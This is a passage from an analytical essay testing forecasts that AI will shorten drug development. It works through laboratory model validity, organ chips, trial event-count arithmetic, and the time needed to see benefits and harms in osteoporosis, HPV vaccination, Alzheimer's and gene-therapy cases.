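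Changing neurons' metabolism can also make them mature faster. The 2023 review *Neurogenesis in primates versus rodents and the value of non-human primate models* describes experiments in which increasing the activity of mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy, made human neurons mature faster both in a dish and in a living brain, while suppressing it slowed the maturation of mouse neurons. In 2026, *Microglia Mitochondria Support Neuronal Maturation via Metabolic and Transcriptional Reprogramming* reported that human neurons given mitochondria from microglia, the brain's immune cells, moved toward a more mature form of energy use within a week. This result shows a change in metabolism, but it is weaker evidence that the neurons worked like adult ones.

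The human tempo is therefore partly adjustable. The EZH2 treatment saved about 15 days out of 50, or 30%. If it saved the same proportion of the nine months that transplanted neurons need, they would still take more than six months.

Speeding up a tissue's development may also change the tissue that results. Some genes that were active in the treated neurons were inactive in untreated ones at both day 35 and day 50. When the researchers gave the drug to brain organoids, the neurons were more active at day 55, but the mix of neuron types shifted and support cells called astrocytes appeared early. A drug company would have to check whether such an organoid still responded to drugs as a normal one does.

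A cell's age is harder to reproduce than its maturity. To make stem cells from an adult, researchers return skin or blood cells to an embryo-like state, which erases the chemical marks of age. *Old enough to be a model?* gives this as one reason neurons made from these stem cells still resemble fetal ones. A brain organoid made from the cells of a 75-year-old with Alzheimer's has that person's genes but has not gone through 75 years of aging.

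### A better model or a million more compounds?

A fast laboratory result helps patients only if it predicts what will happen in people. Jack Scannell, who named Eroom's law, and Jim Bosley measured this predictive validity as the correlation, across many compounds, between laboratory scores and how well the compounds would work in patients. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two matched perfectly, and 0 would mean that the laboratory scores did not help predict which compounds work better in patients.

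Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, calculated how often a drug developer would choose well at different levels of correlation between preclinical test results and a drug's performance in patients. They found that when good drugs are rare, raising the correlation by 0.1 can matter more than testing ten times as many compounds, and sometimes as much as testing 100 times as many.

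The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a single winner. Suppose a company tests 10,000 compounds and develops the one with the highest laboratory score. Scores follow a bell curve, and a compound "works" if it would rank among the best 1% in people, which puts it at least 2.33 standard deviations above average. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely results spread.) The highest of 10,000 scores will typically be about 3.85 standard deviations above average. But part of that score is luck or a quirk of the model, so the expected result in people is smaller:

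expected result in people = correlation × laboratory score

With a correlation of 0.4, the winner's average result in people is 0.4 × 3.85, or 1.54. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 1.93. Both averages are below 2.33, but results in people vary around them, so the winner still has some chance of working.

| Compounds tested | Chance that the winner works, correlation 0.4 | Chance that the winner works, correlation 0.5 |
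|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | 32% |
| 100,000 | 27% | 44% |
| 1,000,000 | 34% | 55% |

The small improvement in the model raises the chance from 20% to 32%. To get a similar result from the old model, the company would have to test about a million compounds. AI that only proposes and screens more molecules moves a company down the table, while AI that finds a more faithful model of the disease moves it to the right. A larger search also helps more when the model is good.

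Adding more tests is a poor substitute for one good test. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, researchers using a single test with a correlation of 0.9 would have to screen 14 candidates for each good one they found, compared with 70 if they used three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6.

They use this argument to explain why research became less productive as its tools improved. A good model of a disease leads to good treatments, after which there is less reason to keep using the model. Researchers then move on to uncured diseases, which often remain uncured because their models are poor. This is a hypothesis, and their calculation shows only that it could account for a decline of the size observed. Nobody has measured the predictive validity of most laboratory models over the decades.

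### Can organ chips replace animals?

Organoids and organ chips are the main candidates for better models. An organ chip is a small device with channels lined by living human cells. Fluid flows through the channels somewhat as blood flows through an organ. *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology* (Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known test of organ chips. Most of its authors worked for Emulate, which makes the chip, and Scannell was also an author.

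The team tested 27 drugs on 870 chips containing four types of human liver cell. They gave each drug at several concentrations and looked for damaged cells, leaking enzymes and a drop in albumin, a protein that healthy liver cells make. Those who gave the drugs and analyzed the results did not know which drug was in which chip. About 12 days passed between loading the first liver cells and the last measurements, far less than a six-month study in rats.

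The headline sensitivity of 87% and specificity of 100% come from the 18 drugs that the team tested on cells from two donors. The chip detected 13 of the 15 harmful drugs (sensitivity) and cleared all three harmless ones (specificity). With so few drugs, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 61.5% to 96%, and the true specificity could be as low as about 29%.

Ewart and colleagues also chose the cutoff for calling a drug harmful after seeing the results. They picked the one that detected the most harmful drugs without a false alarm, which partly explains the perfect specificity. An earlier analysis, which used a cutoff close to one from previous research, gave a sensitivity of 80%.

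Every harmful drug in the study had looked safe enough in animals to go into people, so the chip detected dangers that animal tests had missed. But the study included no harmful drugs that animal tests had stopped, so it cannot show whether the chip would detect those too. It is good evidence for using the chip alongside animal tests, but much weaker evidence for replacing them. Adding the chip would not transform drug development by itself, because liver damage accounts for only 13% of the trial failures caused by safety problems, and the team estimated that using the chip would keep about 11% of toxic drugs out of trials.

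Chips and organoids also leave out much of the body. Most organoids have no working blood vessels, so oxygen and drugs reach their centers poorly. They do not receive a whole person's changing hormones, and they usually lack circulating immune cells. Ewart and colleagues left out one recommended drug, pemoline, because it harms the liver through an immune reaction that their chip might not have reproduced. A drug that is safe for the liver can still harm the heart, and some drugs become toxic only after the liver processes them. Engineers can connect several organs or add immune cells, but someone has to check each new model.

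US policy has nevertheless moved toward these methods. In December 2022, Congress removed the legal requirement to test new drugs on animals before human trials. In September 2024, the FDA admitted Emulate's liver chip to a pilot program for new testing tools, which began its evaluation but was not an approval. In April 2025, the agency announced a plan to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, starting with monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made versions of immune proteins. These are a sensible place to start because many act only on human targets or provoke immune reactions in animals. In December 2025, the FDA proposed in draft guidance that makers of certain antibodies could shorten or skip six-month toxicity studies in monkeys.

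For a drug that qualifies, the change removes months of animal work and some of the cost. It may not speed up approval if the monkey study would have run alongside a longer human trial.

### Checking a new model against people

A model that gives results quickly can still be slow to validate. To learn whether it predicts human results, researchers compare its predictions with what happens to patients, which may take years if the outcome is a stroke or dementia. Ewart and colleagues list this delay among the practical obstacles to testing new models. Even if an AI designed a much better organoid in a week, researchers could need years to show that it was better.

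Researchers can avoid much of the wait for clinical results by testing their models against results that are already known. The liver-chip team didn't need new patients, because doctors already knew which of the 27 drugs had harmed people. Old trials contain thousands of other results, including failures, and hospitals have stored blood and tissue from people whose later health is on record. Researchers could grow organoids from patients who did and didn't respond to a drug, then check within months whether the organoids would have predicted the difference. Scannell and Bosley similarly recommend a standard collection of drugs for each area of medicine, which laboratories could use to compare their models.

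The supply of known drugs limits how precise such checks can be. By the usual statistical formula, it takes results for about 500 drugs to show reliably that a model's correlation is 0.5 when a rival's is known to be 0.4. Scannell and Bosley put the number of approved drug molecules at only about 1,000 across all diseases. Failed drugs add to the total, but companies keep many of those results private. So the improvement that was worth nearly a hundredfold increase in screening could be too small to detect in any single disease. A large improvement would be easier to confirm, since telling a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.4 takes only about 20 drugs.

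Old records are most useful for checking models of common kinds of harm, because many drugs have damaged the liver or heart. They are much less useful for diseases that no drug has stopped. A new model of such a disease can be checked only against failed drugs, and a model in which every drug failed would pass that test. Checking whether the model can identify a drug that works requires a first success, which only a new trial can supply.

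That trial can sometimes be short. In the CAR-T studies that Teslo describes, the number of engineered cells in patients' blood peaked around day 28, so after a month immunologists could compare the result with their laboratory predictions. A trial of Alzheimer's prevention would take far longer.

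## Does a drug that works very well need a shorter trial?

Amodei hopes for one-year trials because he thinks large effects are quicker to prove, though he concedes that drugs that barely work explain "by no means all" of the slowness of trials today. In his 2026 interview with Patel, he added that regulators may not need "all this superstructure" once drugs are clearly safe and effective. Anyone can check the claim about trial length with the formula statisticians use to plan event-driven trials.

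### How many events a trial has to collect

An event-driven trial estimates a hazard ratio (HR). Statisticians work with its natural logarithm, ln(HR), which is 0 when the drug does nothing and equally far from 0 whether the drug halves or doubles the rate of heart attacks. When half the participants get the drug, the standard error of ln(HR), the typical size of a chance deviation, is about 2/√D, where D is the number of events. Adding participants therefore makes the estimate more precise only by adding events.

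The designers then set two standards. At the usual 5% significance level, they claim an effect only if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from 0, which happens one time in 20 with a useless drug. They also want 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expect, and for this the true effect has to lie a further 1.28 standard errors out. The total is 3.24 standard errors:

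|ln(HR)| = 3.24 × 2/√D

Solving for D gives

D = 42 / (ln(HR))²

This is Schoenfeld's formula, which *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* gives in its general form. For a hazard ratio of 0.8, the squared logarithm is 0.0498, and the trial needs about 844 events. For a hazard ratio of 0.5, the squared logarithm is 0.480, and the trial needs 88 events. *An approach to trial design and analysis* lists nearly the same number for a hazard ratio of 0.8, 845 events.

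The trial then has to run until participants have had that many events. Suppose 10,000 people join, and half are in a control group where 2% have a heart attack each year. The control group will have 100 heart attacks a year. With a hazard ratio of 0.8, the treated group will have 80, for a total of 180 a year, so reaching the required 844 will take 4.7 years. With a hazard ratio of 0.5, the total will be only 150 a year, but the trial will need just 88, which will take seven months.

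| Hazard ratio | Events needed | Time with 10,000 people | People needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 844 | 4.7 years | 47,000 |
| 0.7 | 331 | 1.9 years | 19,500 |
| 0.5 | 88 | 7 months | 5,900 |
| 0.2 | 17 | 7 weeks | 1,400 |

These times leave out enrollment. They also ignore that people stop being counted after their first event, and accounting for this would lengthen the longest trial to about 4.9 years. Even so, the arithmetic strongly supports Amodei. A drug that halves the event rate can be tested in an eighth of the time needed for one that cuts it by a fifth, or the drug company could run a much smaller trial instead.

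### The fastest trials so far

Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine is the best-known example. According to *Vaccine Development against COVID-19*, the companies began testing it in people on 29 April 2020 under one protocol that covered all three phases, so they did not have to finish one trial before setting up the next. *RNA-Based COVID-19 vaccine candidates with clinical phase trials in progress* reports that the final stage enrolled more than 43,000 people between 27 July and 14 November. The companies had planned for 30,000.

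By the final analysis, 170 participants had caught COVID-19 at least a week after their second dose, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* gives the efficacy as 95%, with a range of uncertainty from 90.3% to 97.6%. The FDA authorized emergency use of the vaccine on 11 December, about seven and a half months after the first human tests and four and a half months after the final stage of testing began.

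Those results correspond to a hazard ratio of about 0.05. By the formula, five cases would have been enough to tell such a vaccine from a useless one, although the formula is only rough for numbers that small. The companies had planned for 164 cases because they assumed the vaccine would be 60% effective and had to show that it was more than 30% effective. Cases then accumulated quickly during the winter surge, and the first analysis, which the companies announced on 9 November, already included 94.

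By then, the safety data were taking longer to collect than the efficacy data. The FDA wanted at least half the participants to have two months of follow-up after their second dose, and *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that the median was about two months at authorization. Pfizer also made doses before it knew whether the vaccine worked, and in July the US government had agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million of them if the FDA authorized the vaccine. Making doses early allowed vaccinations to start sooner, but the trial still had to wait for illnesses and side effects to appear among its participants.

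Amodei thinks approval should have taken about two months, but he doesn't say when those months begin. If they begin with the first injections, they end in late June 2020, when Pfizer and BioNTech were still comparing two candidate vaccines at several doses. *COVID-19 vaccine development* describes 13 groups of 15 adults, in which both candidates produced plenty of antibodies and one caused fewer side effects. Nobody yet knew whether either prevented the disease. If the two months begin with the final stage of testing, they end in late September, when even the earliest volunteers had been followed for only about a month of the period that counted toward the result. That might have been enough to show that the vaccine worked, but not how long protection lasted or whether it caused uncommon harms.

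Approving a product early can also make some of those gaps permanent. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* points out that once volunteers in the placebo group could get the vaccine, a long-term blinded comparison became impossible. Amodei could fairly answer that the risk was worth taking because thousands of people were dying every day. That is a good argument for acting on less knowledge, but it doesn't show that we can get the knowledge faster.

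Imatinib, a pill for chronic myeloid leukemia, is one of the best examples outside a pandemic. This cancer fills the blood with white cells, so doctors can see within weeks whether a drug is working. The first patients took imatinib in June 1998. In 2001 Brian Druker's team reported on 54 patients who took at least 300 milligrams a day after interferon, the standard treatment, had failed. Blood counts returned to normal in 53 of them, and most responded within four weeks. The FDA approved the drug in May 2001 without waiting for a randomized comparison, because patients at that stage almost never recovered normal counts on their own. Novartis had started a randomized trial of 1,106 patients in 2000 and continued it after the approval.

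Imatinib still took almost three years from first patient to approval, three times what Amodei allows for a very good drug. Its trials also had an advantage, because doctors can track the disease it treats in a blood sample. Regulators approved it based on blood and bone-marrow tests, and the evidence that patients lived much longer came later.

### What a short trial misses

Even a very effective treatment takes time to start working. *Effectiveness of Pfizer Vaccine BNT162b2 Against SARS-CoV-2 in Americans 16 and Older* reports that significant protection began only 12 days after the first dose. But if the drug in the table that halves heart attacks needed six months to take effect, all 88 events in its trial would occur before the drug had any effect.

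The formula misleads here because it assumes that the hazard ratio stays the same throughout. Statisticians have developed tests that allow for a changing effect, but these tests need more events and still cannot detect a benefit before it begins. For a hazard ratio of 0.75, *An approach to trial design and analysis* found that one such test needs 613 events instead of 509.

Detecting rare harms takes many participants. If a drug harms a fraction p of the people who take it, the chance that none of n people is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if none of n people suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

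A very effective drug can be proven to work in a trial too small to detect rare harms. In the table, a trial of 1,400 people could show the benefit of a drug with a hazard ratio of 0.2 in a year, but only 700 of them would take it. If none of the 700 had liver failure, the true rate could still be 1 in 230 under the rule. That risk might be acceptable in a drug that treats a deadly cancer, but not in a pill that millions of healthy people take to prevent one. The vaccine trial was much larger, but even with about 21,700 people vaccinated, it could not rule out a harm that struck fewer than 1 in 7,200. Doctors recognized myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, as a side effect only in 2021, after millions of people had received the vaccine. It mainly affected young men, who made up only a small part of the trial.

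Some harms are hard to find because they slightly raise the rate of a disease that is already common. The event formula applies to these harms too. Because ln(1.25) and ln(0.8) are equally far from 0, detecting a 25% increase in the rate of strokes takes 844 strokes, the same number as detecting a 20% reduction. This is true even if the drug's main benefit is large enough to prove with fewer events.

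Merck tested odanacatib, an osteoporosis drug, in more than 16,000 women. In 2012 an independent committee recommended closing the main trial early because the drug was clearly preventing fractures. Merck kept following the women, and a later analysis found that those on the drug had more strokes. The company then abandoned the drug. IFP's *Why validating an endpoint took twelve years* estimates that the 12-year program cost $1.6 billion in today's money.

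Other harms appear only after years of use, so a larger trial won't reveal them unless it also lasts longer. Doctors had prescribed bisphosphonates, the most common osteoporosis drugs, for about a decade before they recognized that long-term use can occasionally cause an unusual fracture of the thigh bone. For drugs that people take long term against conditions that are not life-threatening, an international guideline already sets a modest minimum of 100 people treated for a year before approval. Unless regulators changed that rule, no such drug could go from its first human dose to approval within Amodei's one year.

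### Teslo's osteoporosis case

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo argues that Amodei confuses how likely a drug is to succeed with how long its trial takes. Better design can raise a drug's chance of success without shortening the trial, because researchers still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for outcomes. She attributes the forecast of one-year trials to Amodei's interview, but in the transcript Patel supposes a year, while Amodei says only that trials will go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". However, the one-year figure does appear in Amodei's 2024 essay.

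Her main evidence comes from osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers can imitate it well in rats by removing the ovaries. According to Teslo, 83.7% of osteoporosis drugs that enter Phase 3 succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet companies have largely lost interest, and only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are so infrequent that a Phase 3 trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, lasts three to five years, and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

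The 57.8% matches BIO's average, but Teslo's text does not name the study behind the 83.7%. Even if that figure is right, the rat model may not be the only reason for it, because companies can measure bone density in Phase 2 and drop weak drugs before Phase 3. *A Comparison of Osteoblast and Osteoclast In Vitro Co-Culture Models* also notes that rats lack the well-developed system that renews dense bone in humans, and results on bone loss in rats do not show whether a drug could cause strokes.

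The trial sizes are at the upper end of the range. IFP, which published Teslo's longer case study, gives the same range but also reports that romosozumab, the most recently approved drug, needed just over 11,000 people across two trials. One of the two leading drugs in development was only in Phase 2. Pharmaceutical Technology cites a count of more than 170 active osteoporosis drugs, though this probably includes many laboratory projects. So the shortage is of drugs close to approval, not of ideas, which fits Teslo's explanation that companies are reluctant to run the final trial. She also cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%.

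The osteoporosis case is weaker evidence against Amodei's argument than it first appears. His argument depends on the size of a drug's effect, while a high success rate shows only that drugs usually beat the placebo. An industry whose drugs each prevented one fracture in ten would need enormous trials, even if 90% of those drugs succeeded.

### Would a much stronger bone drug escape?

Some osteoporosis drugs already have large effects. In the main trial of denosumab, an injected antibody, 7.2% of the women on placebo had a new spinal fracture within three years, compared with 2.3% of those on the drug. By the formula, 33 spinal fractures are enough to show a difference that big. A group of 10,000 such women would have that many in less than three months, but the trial followed 7,868 women for three years.

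One reason is that hip fractures, the ones most likely to kill or disable, are rare. Only 1.2% of the placebo group had one in three years, or about 0.4% a year, and denosumab cut the rate by 40%. Detecting a 40% reduction with 90% power would take 161 hip fractures, and a trial of 10,000 women would need five years to record that many. If a new drug cut hip fractures by 80%, a trial of the same size would need only 17 and could finish in under nine months. Amodei is right on this point, and the cheaper trial would also address part of Teslo's worry about investment.

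But such a drug may be hard to make. Teslo notes that fractures also depend on age, other illnesses and how often people fall, and a drug that only strengthens bone doesn't prevent falls. A new drug would also face tougher competition than denosumab did. IFP reports that Mary Bouxsein, an orthopedics researcher at Harvard, warned in 2008 that partly effective treatments were making it harder to prove that a new one was better. Doctors have long questioned whether it is right to give a placebo to women at high risk. Healio's *Endpoints beyond fracture promise to facilitate shorter trials, new osteoporosis research* (2021) reports that the experts who met in the early 2000s to discuss the problem still considered proof that a drug reduces fractures "essential". The FDA (2025) has since relaxed that requirement by accepting hip bone density as a substitute.

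If the new drug were tested against one as good as denosumab, the comparison group would have 12 hip fractures a year instead of 20, and the hazard ratio would be 0.33 instead of 0.2. The trial would need 35 fractures, which would take more than two years to occur among 10,000 women.

A reader who commented on Teslo's essay at Asimov Press went further, arguing that if a miracle drug leaves every patient healthy by every measure within a few months, nobody needs a 15-year study to see that it works. That is convincing for leukemia, where patients start out visibly ill. It is less convincing for preventing hip fractures, because about 99.6% of the untreated women in the denosumab trial did not break a hip in any given year. At first, a perfect drug would look much like a placebo. Its makers would need at least six hip fractures, all in the comparison group, to rule out chance at the usual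 5% level. In a trial of 10,000 women, that would take almost four months against a placebo and six against denosumab, however well the new drug worked, because the wait depends on how often women in the comparison group break a hip.

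## How long must patients be watched before benefit or harm appears?

Hip fractures can happen on any day, so a large trial of a bone drug starts recording them at once. Some diseases take years to show because damage builds up long before anyone feels ill. A disease's natural history, meaning its course and speed without treatment, sets the minimum time researchers must watch patients. If a treatment prevents damage that would have caused symptoms five years later, treated and untreated people will have similar symptoms for five years, even in a very large trial.

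A simple formula separates the two parts of the wait:

length of trial = L + D / (N × r)

A trial must last through the lag before the prevented damage would have shown, and then long enough to collect the outcomes it needs. The second period is shorter when the trial has more participants or when a larger share of them have an outcome each year. Suppose a drug halves the rate of heart attacks, but only from the sixth year. By the earlier calculation, a trial of 10,000 people needs seven months to collect 88 heart attacks, so with the lag it would last five years and seven months. With 100,000 people, it would last five years and three weeks. In practice the lag varies from person to person, and a huge trial can sometimes detect a difference among people with the shortest lags before most people's lag has passed.

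### From two days to a decade

A drug's benefit can appear quickly in people who are already ill. FDA guidance lets companies judge an antibiotic for skin infections by whether the inflamed area shrinks by at least a fifth within 48 to 72 hours. Ramsey and colleagues (2011) gave ivacaftor to people with one mutation that causes cystic fibrosis, and their breathing improved within two weeks. Feld and colleagues (2015) cleared hepatitis C from 99% of patients with 12 weeks of pills, then waited another 12 weeks to confirm that the virus had not returned. In a trial of vemurafenib for advanced melanoma, Chapman and colleagues (2011) estimated that 84% of patients on the drug were alive after six months, compared with 64% on chemotherapy.

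The wait is longer when the treatment slows or prevents an illness. Yourman and colleagues (2021) pooled eight trials of statins, the common cholesterol drugs, in people without known heart disease. It took two and a half years to prevent one heart attack, stroke or similar event per 100 people treated. *Donanemab in Early Symptomatic Alzheimer's Disease* reports that the antibody donanemab slowed decline compared with placebo over 76 weeks. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026) report the time since vaccination in *Extended follow-up of invasive cervical cancer risk after quadrivalent HPV vaccination*.

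| Condition | Time from treatment to visible benefit | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial skin infection | 2–3 days | Size of the inflamed area | FDA guidance |
| Cystic fibrosis | 2 weeks | Breathing | Ramsey and colleagues |
| Hepatitis C | 24 weeks | Virus gone from the blood | Feld and colleagues |
| Advanced melanoma | 6 months | Survival | Chapman and colleagues |
| Heart disease (prevention) | 2.5 years | Heart attacks and strokes | Yourman and colleagues |
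| Early Alzheimer's disease | 76 weeks | Speed of decline | *Donanemab in Early Symptomatic Alzheimer's Disease* |
| Cervical cancer (prevention) | 7–9 years after vaccination before age 17 | New cancers | Wu and colleagues |

These times are not strictly comparable. The 76 weeks are the planned length of the comparison, so the two groups may have begun to differ earlier. The hepatitis C figure is based on measurements of the virus, while the liver failure and liver cancer that treatment prevents would have taken years to appear.

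### Fourteen years to see fewer cervical cancers

Long-lasting infection with human papillomavirus (HPV) is the main cause of cervical cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Gardasil, the first HPV vaccine, on 8 June 2006. Its maker, Merck, had tested it in about 21,000 women and followed some of them for up to five years. Among women not already infected, the vaccine prevented nearly all the precancerous growths caused by the virus types it covers. The FDA acknowledged that the studies were "not long enough for cervical cancer to develop", but considered it highly likely that preventing the growths would prevent the cancers.

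The first population-level evidence that HPV vaccination reduces the risk of invasive cervical cancer came on 30 September 2020. Lei, Ploner and colleagues (2020), in *HPV vaccination and the risk of invasive cervical cancer*, used Swedish registers to follow 1.67 million girls and women from 2006 to 2017. They found 19 cervical cancers among the vaccinated and 538 among the unvaccinated. After adjusting for age, family income and other differences, they estimated that vaccination before age 17 cut the risk by 88% and vaccination between 17 and 30 by 53%. Lei called the protection "something we have long suspected", according to Karolinska Institutet's *HPV vaccine effective against cervical cancer* (2020).

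A shortage of participants does not explain most of that delay. The Swedish registers supplied more than 800,000 person-years (one person followed for one year) from the first three years after vaccination in girls vaccinated before age 17. Wu and colleagues found no cervical cancers in this group for six years. But they also found none in unvaccinated girls under 18, so vaccinating ten times as many 12-year-olds would have added almost nothing to the comparison.

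Among women vaccinated at 17 or older, a clear reduction in cervical cancer appeared only 10 to 12 years later, probably because many already had HPV, which the vaccine does not treat. Smaller countries may have to wait longer for a clear result. *Association Between Human Papillomavirus Vaccination and the Risk of Cervical Cancer*, an Israeli study, estimated a 72% lower risk among those vaccinated before 18, but included too few cancers to rule out chance.

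People benefited from vaccination before the proof came, because regulators had acted on a well-supported prediction that turned out to be right. By the end of 2019, before the Swedish result, 124 countries and territories had national vaccination programs. *Cancer of the cervix uteri* (2025) reports that England had seen 448 fewer cervical cancers than expected by June 2019.

### Trying to prevent Alzheimer's disease

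Alzheimer's researchers have made a similar prediction about amyloid, a protein that forms deposits in the brain, but with less success so far. The deposits begin to build up more than a decade before symptoms. *Change in Digital Cognitive Test Performance between Solanezumab and Placebo Groups* cites models in which up to 30 years pass between this stage and dementia.

The A4 trial tested whether solanezumab, an antibody against amyloid, could slow mental decline before it became noticeable. *Trial of Solanezumab in Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease* (Sperling, Donohue and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,169 people aged 65 to 85 with raised amyloid but no impairment. Each was due to receive the antibody or a placebo for 240 weeks, about four and a half years. Including enrollment, the blinded part of the trial lasted from 2014 to 2022.

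Solanezumab did not help. On a combined score for memory and thinking, the treated group fell by an average of 1.43 points and the placebo group by 1.13. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.82 points in favor of placebo to 0.22 points in favor of the drug. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a benefit of at least 0.53 points, so this is good evidence against a benefit that large, although about 30% of participants had no final score.

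The trial also shows how long a mistake can go unnoticed. In 2017 another study suggested that the dose was too low, so the A4 team quadrupled it and extended the trial. By then about 970 people had enrolled. Even after the change, amyloid kept building up in both groups, though more slowly with the drug. The trial therefore provides little evidence about newer antibodies that remove existing deposits.

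Two large trials are testing such antibodies in people without symptoms. AHEAD 3-45, which tests lecanemab, began in 2020. Eisai, which developed the drug, says enrollment finished in October 2024. Treatment lasts 216 weeks, so the last participants should finish around the end of 2028. Eli Lilly's trial of donanemab began in August 2021. Its registry entry, *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)*, last updated in January 2026, gives an expected completion date of November 2027. The trial has an estimated 2,996 participants, including about 800 in a later safety study, and can follow people for up to 332 weeks, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the entry.

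Other trials enroll families with rare mutations that cause Alzheimer's at a fairly predictable age, often before 60. Solanezumab failed in these families too, and *Immunotherapy for Alzheimer's disease* notes that treated patients did slightly worse on cognitive tests. A trial of crenezumab in 252 members of a large Colombian family found no significant benefit after five to eight years. The most hopeful result comes from an extension study of gantenerumab, in which Bateman and colleagues (2025) found that 22 people treated for an average of about eight years developed symptoms at roughly half the rate of untreated people outside the trial. With so few people and no randomized comparison, the difference could still be chance. Researchers are also testing a newer antibody, remternetug, in inherited Alzheimer's, according to Psychiatric Times' *Updates on Remternetug for Alzheimer Disease*.

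### Harms that take years to appear

Harms also take time to develop. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic estrogen, to prevent miscarriage. In 1953, Dieckmann and colleagues reported a trial in which about 840 women took it without benefit, but doctors kept prescribing it. In 1971, Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer described eight young women in New England with a vaginal cancer almost unknown at their age. Seven of their mothers had taken DES while pregnant, compared with none of the mothers of 32 healthy women. Later that year, the FDA warned against using DES in pregnancy.

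The patients were between 15 and 22 when they fell ill, so no trial could have found the danger much sooner. Even a long trial would probably have missed it. The cancer affects about one in 1,000 exposed daughters, and the women who took DES in the 1953 trial would have had about 420 daughters, so the chance that none of them would develop it was roughly two in three. Doctors noticed the link only because the cancer was so unusual.

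Some gene therapies have caused blood cancers after a shorter delay. These therapies use a modified virus to insert a working gene into a patient's blood stem cells. If the new gene lands near one that controls growth, it can push the cell toward cancer, but the cell usually needs further mutations, which take time. In early trials in Paris and London, five of 20 boys treated for a severe immune deficiency developed leukemia between two and six years after treatment.

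Researchers then turned to other viruses that seemed safer. Skysona, a therapy that uses one of these viruses, treats cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, a brain disease that can disable or kill boys within a few years. Duncan and colleagues (2024) reported blood cancers in 7 of 67 boys, diagnosed between 14 and 92 months after treatment, so a one-year trial would have ended before any of them were diagnosed. The FDA approved Skysona in 2022 and in 2025 restricted it to patients without a matched stem-cell donor.

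The FDA now recommends following patients for up to 15 years after they receive a gene therapy that inserts itself into their DNA. Most of that follow-up happens after approval, so it need not delay access to the treatment, but the first patients accept a risk that nobody can yet measure.

### What a shorter wait gives up

If a trial enrolls people at high genetic risk, more of them will develop the disease before it ends. In the inherited forms of Alzheimer's, researchers can choose participants close to the age at which a parent fell ill. But these families are rare, so the trials are small. The results also may not apply to a 75-year-old who developed the disease for other reasons than making too much amyloid from birth. Even among people at high risk, a benefit can take years to appear. Burn and colleagues gave aspirin or placebo to 861 people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition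 that often causes bowel cancer. They found no benefit after an average of 29 months, but by 2020, with at least ten years of planned follow-up, the aspirin group had about a third fewer bowel cancers.

Testing a treatment in sick people first is faster, as the donanemab trial shows. If the treatment helps them, it is also reasonable to test it for prevention. The risk is that researchers will reject a treatment that works only before damage begins. HPV vaccination would have failed such a test, because the original trials showed that it did not help women against virus types they already carried.

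Starting with patients also makes long-term effects harder to measure, because withholding a drug that works soon becomes difficult. In the donanemab trial, the placebo group could start taking the drug after 76 weeks. *Donanemab in early symptomatic Alzheimer’s disease* (2026) reports that the benefit kept growing over three years, but the later comparison relies on patients from a separate observational study, who may have differed from the trial's participants in ways that statistical adjustment missed.

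More sensitive tests can reveal a small change sooner. The number of people a trial needs rises with the square of the random variation in its measurements. If a better test had halved that variation, the A4 trial could have used about 290 people instead of 1,150. Or, if the drug's effect grew steadily, the trial could have kept its 1,150 people and finished in about half the time. The actual gains will be smaller, because some of the variation comes from true differences between people. A very sensitive test may also detect a change too small for patients to notice, and it cannot detect a decline that has not started.

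Blood tests should speed up recruitment, but they won't shorten the wait for participants to decline. The A4 team had to scan the brains of 4,485 people to find 1,322 with raised amyloid. Eli Lilly says in *Lilly to present Alzheimer's disease diagnostic and therapeutic research at AAIC 2026* (2026) that a blood test identified such people about as well as scans did.

Genetic studies can show the effects of differences that have already lasted for decades. Some people inherit a broken copy of the gene *PCSK9*, which lowers their cholesterol from birth. Cohen and colleagues (2006) found that Black Americans with such mutations had 28% lower LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, and 88% less coronary heart disease over 15 years than those without them. In a trial of evolocumab, a drug that blocks the protein this gene encodes, Sabatine and colleagues (2017) found that the drug lowered LDL cholesterol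 by 59% but reduced heart attacks, strokes and similar events by only 15% over about two years.

The difference may come largely from how long people had low cholesterol, which makes inherited variants valuable for estimating effects that take too long to appear in a trial. But they cannot show whether starting treatment at 60 works as well as having the variant from birth. They also provide no information about a drug's unintended effects, and drugs against targets with genetic support still often fail.

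### Curing an illness and preventing one

A doctor can watch one patient's infection clear or breathing improve, and compare the patient's condition with the weeks before treatment. But researchers can detect prevention only by comparing groups, because nobody can tell which women a vaccine saved from cancer.

Amodei forecasts both kinds of progress. If powerful AI produced cures for current infections or for symptoms of genetic disease, patients and doctors could see many of them work within months. His forecast of 95% fewer new cancers would take much longer to check. A cure for established cancer could make prevention less urgent, and the slow evidence would then matter less. Treating established disease looks less promising for Alzheimer's, because Amodei expects existing damage to be very difficult to reverse. If prevention is the only option, a trial as long as A4 would use eight years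 of a ten-year window, leaving no time for a second if it failed.

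## Can a lab measurement stand in for the outcome patients care about?

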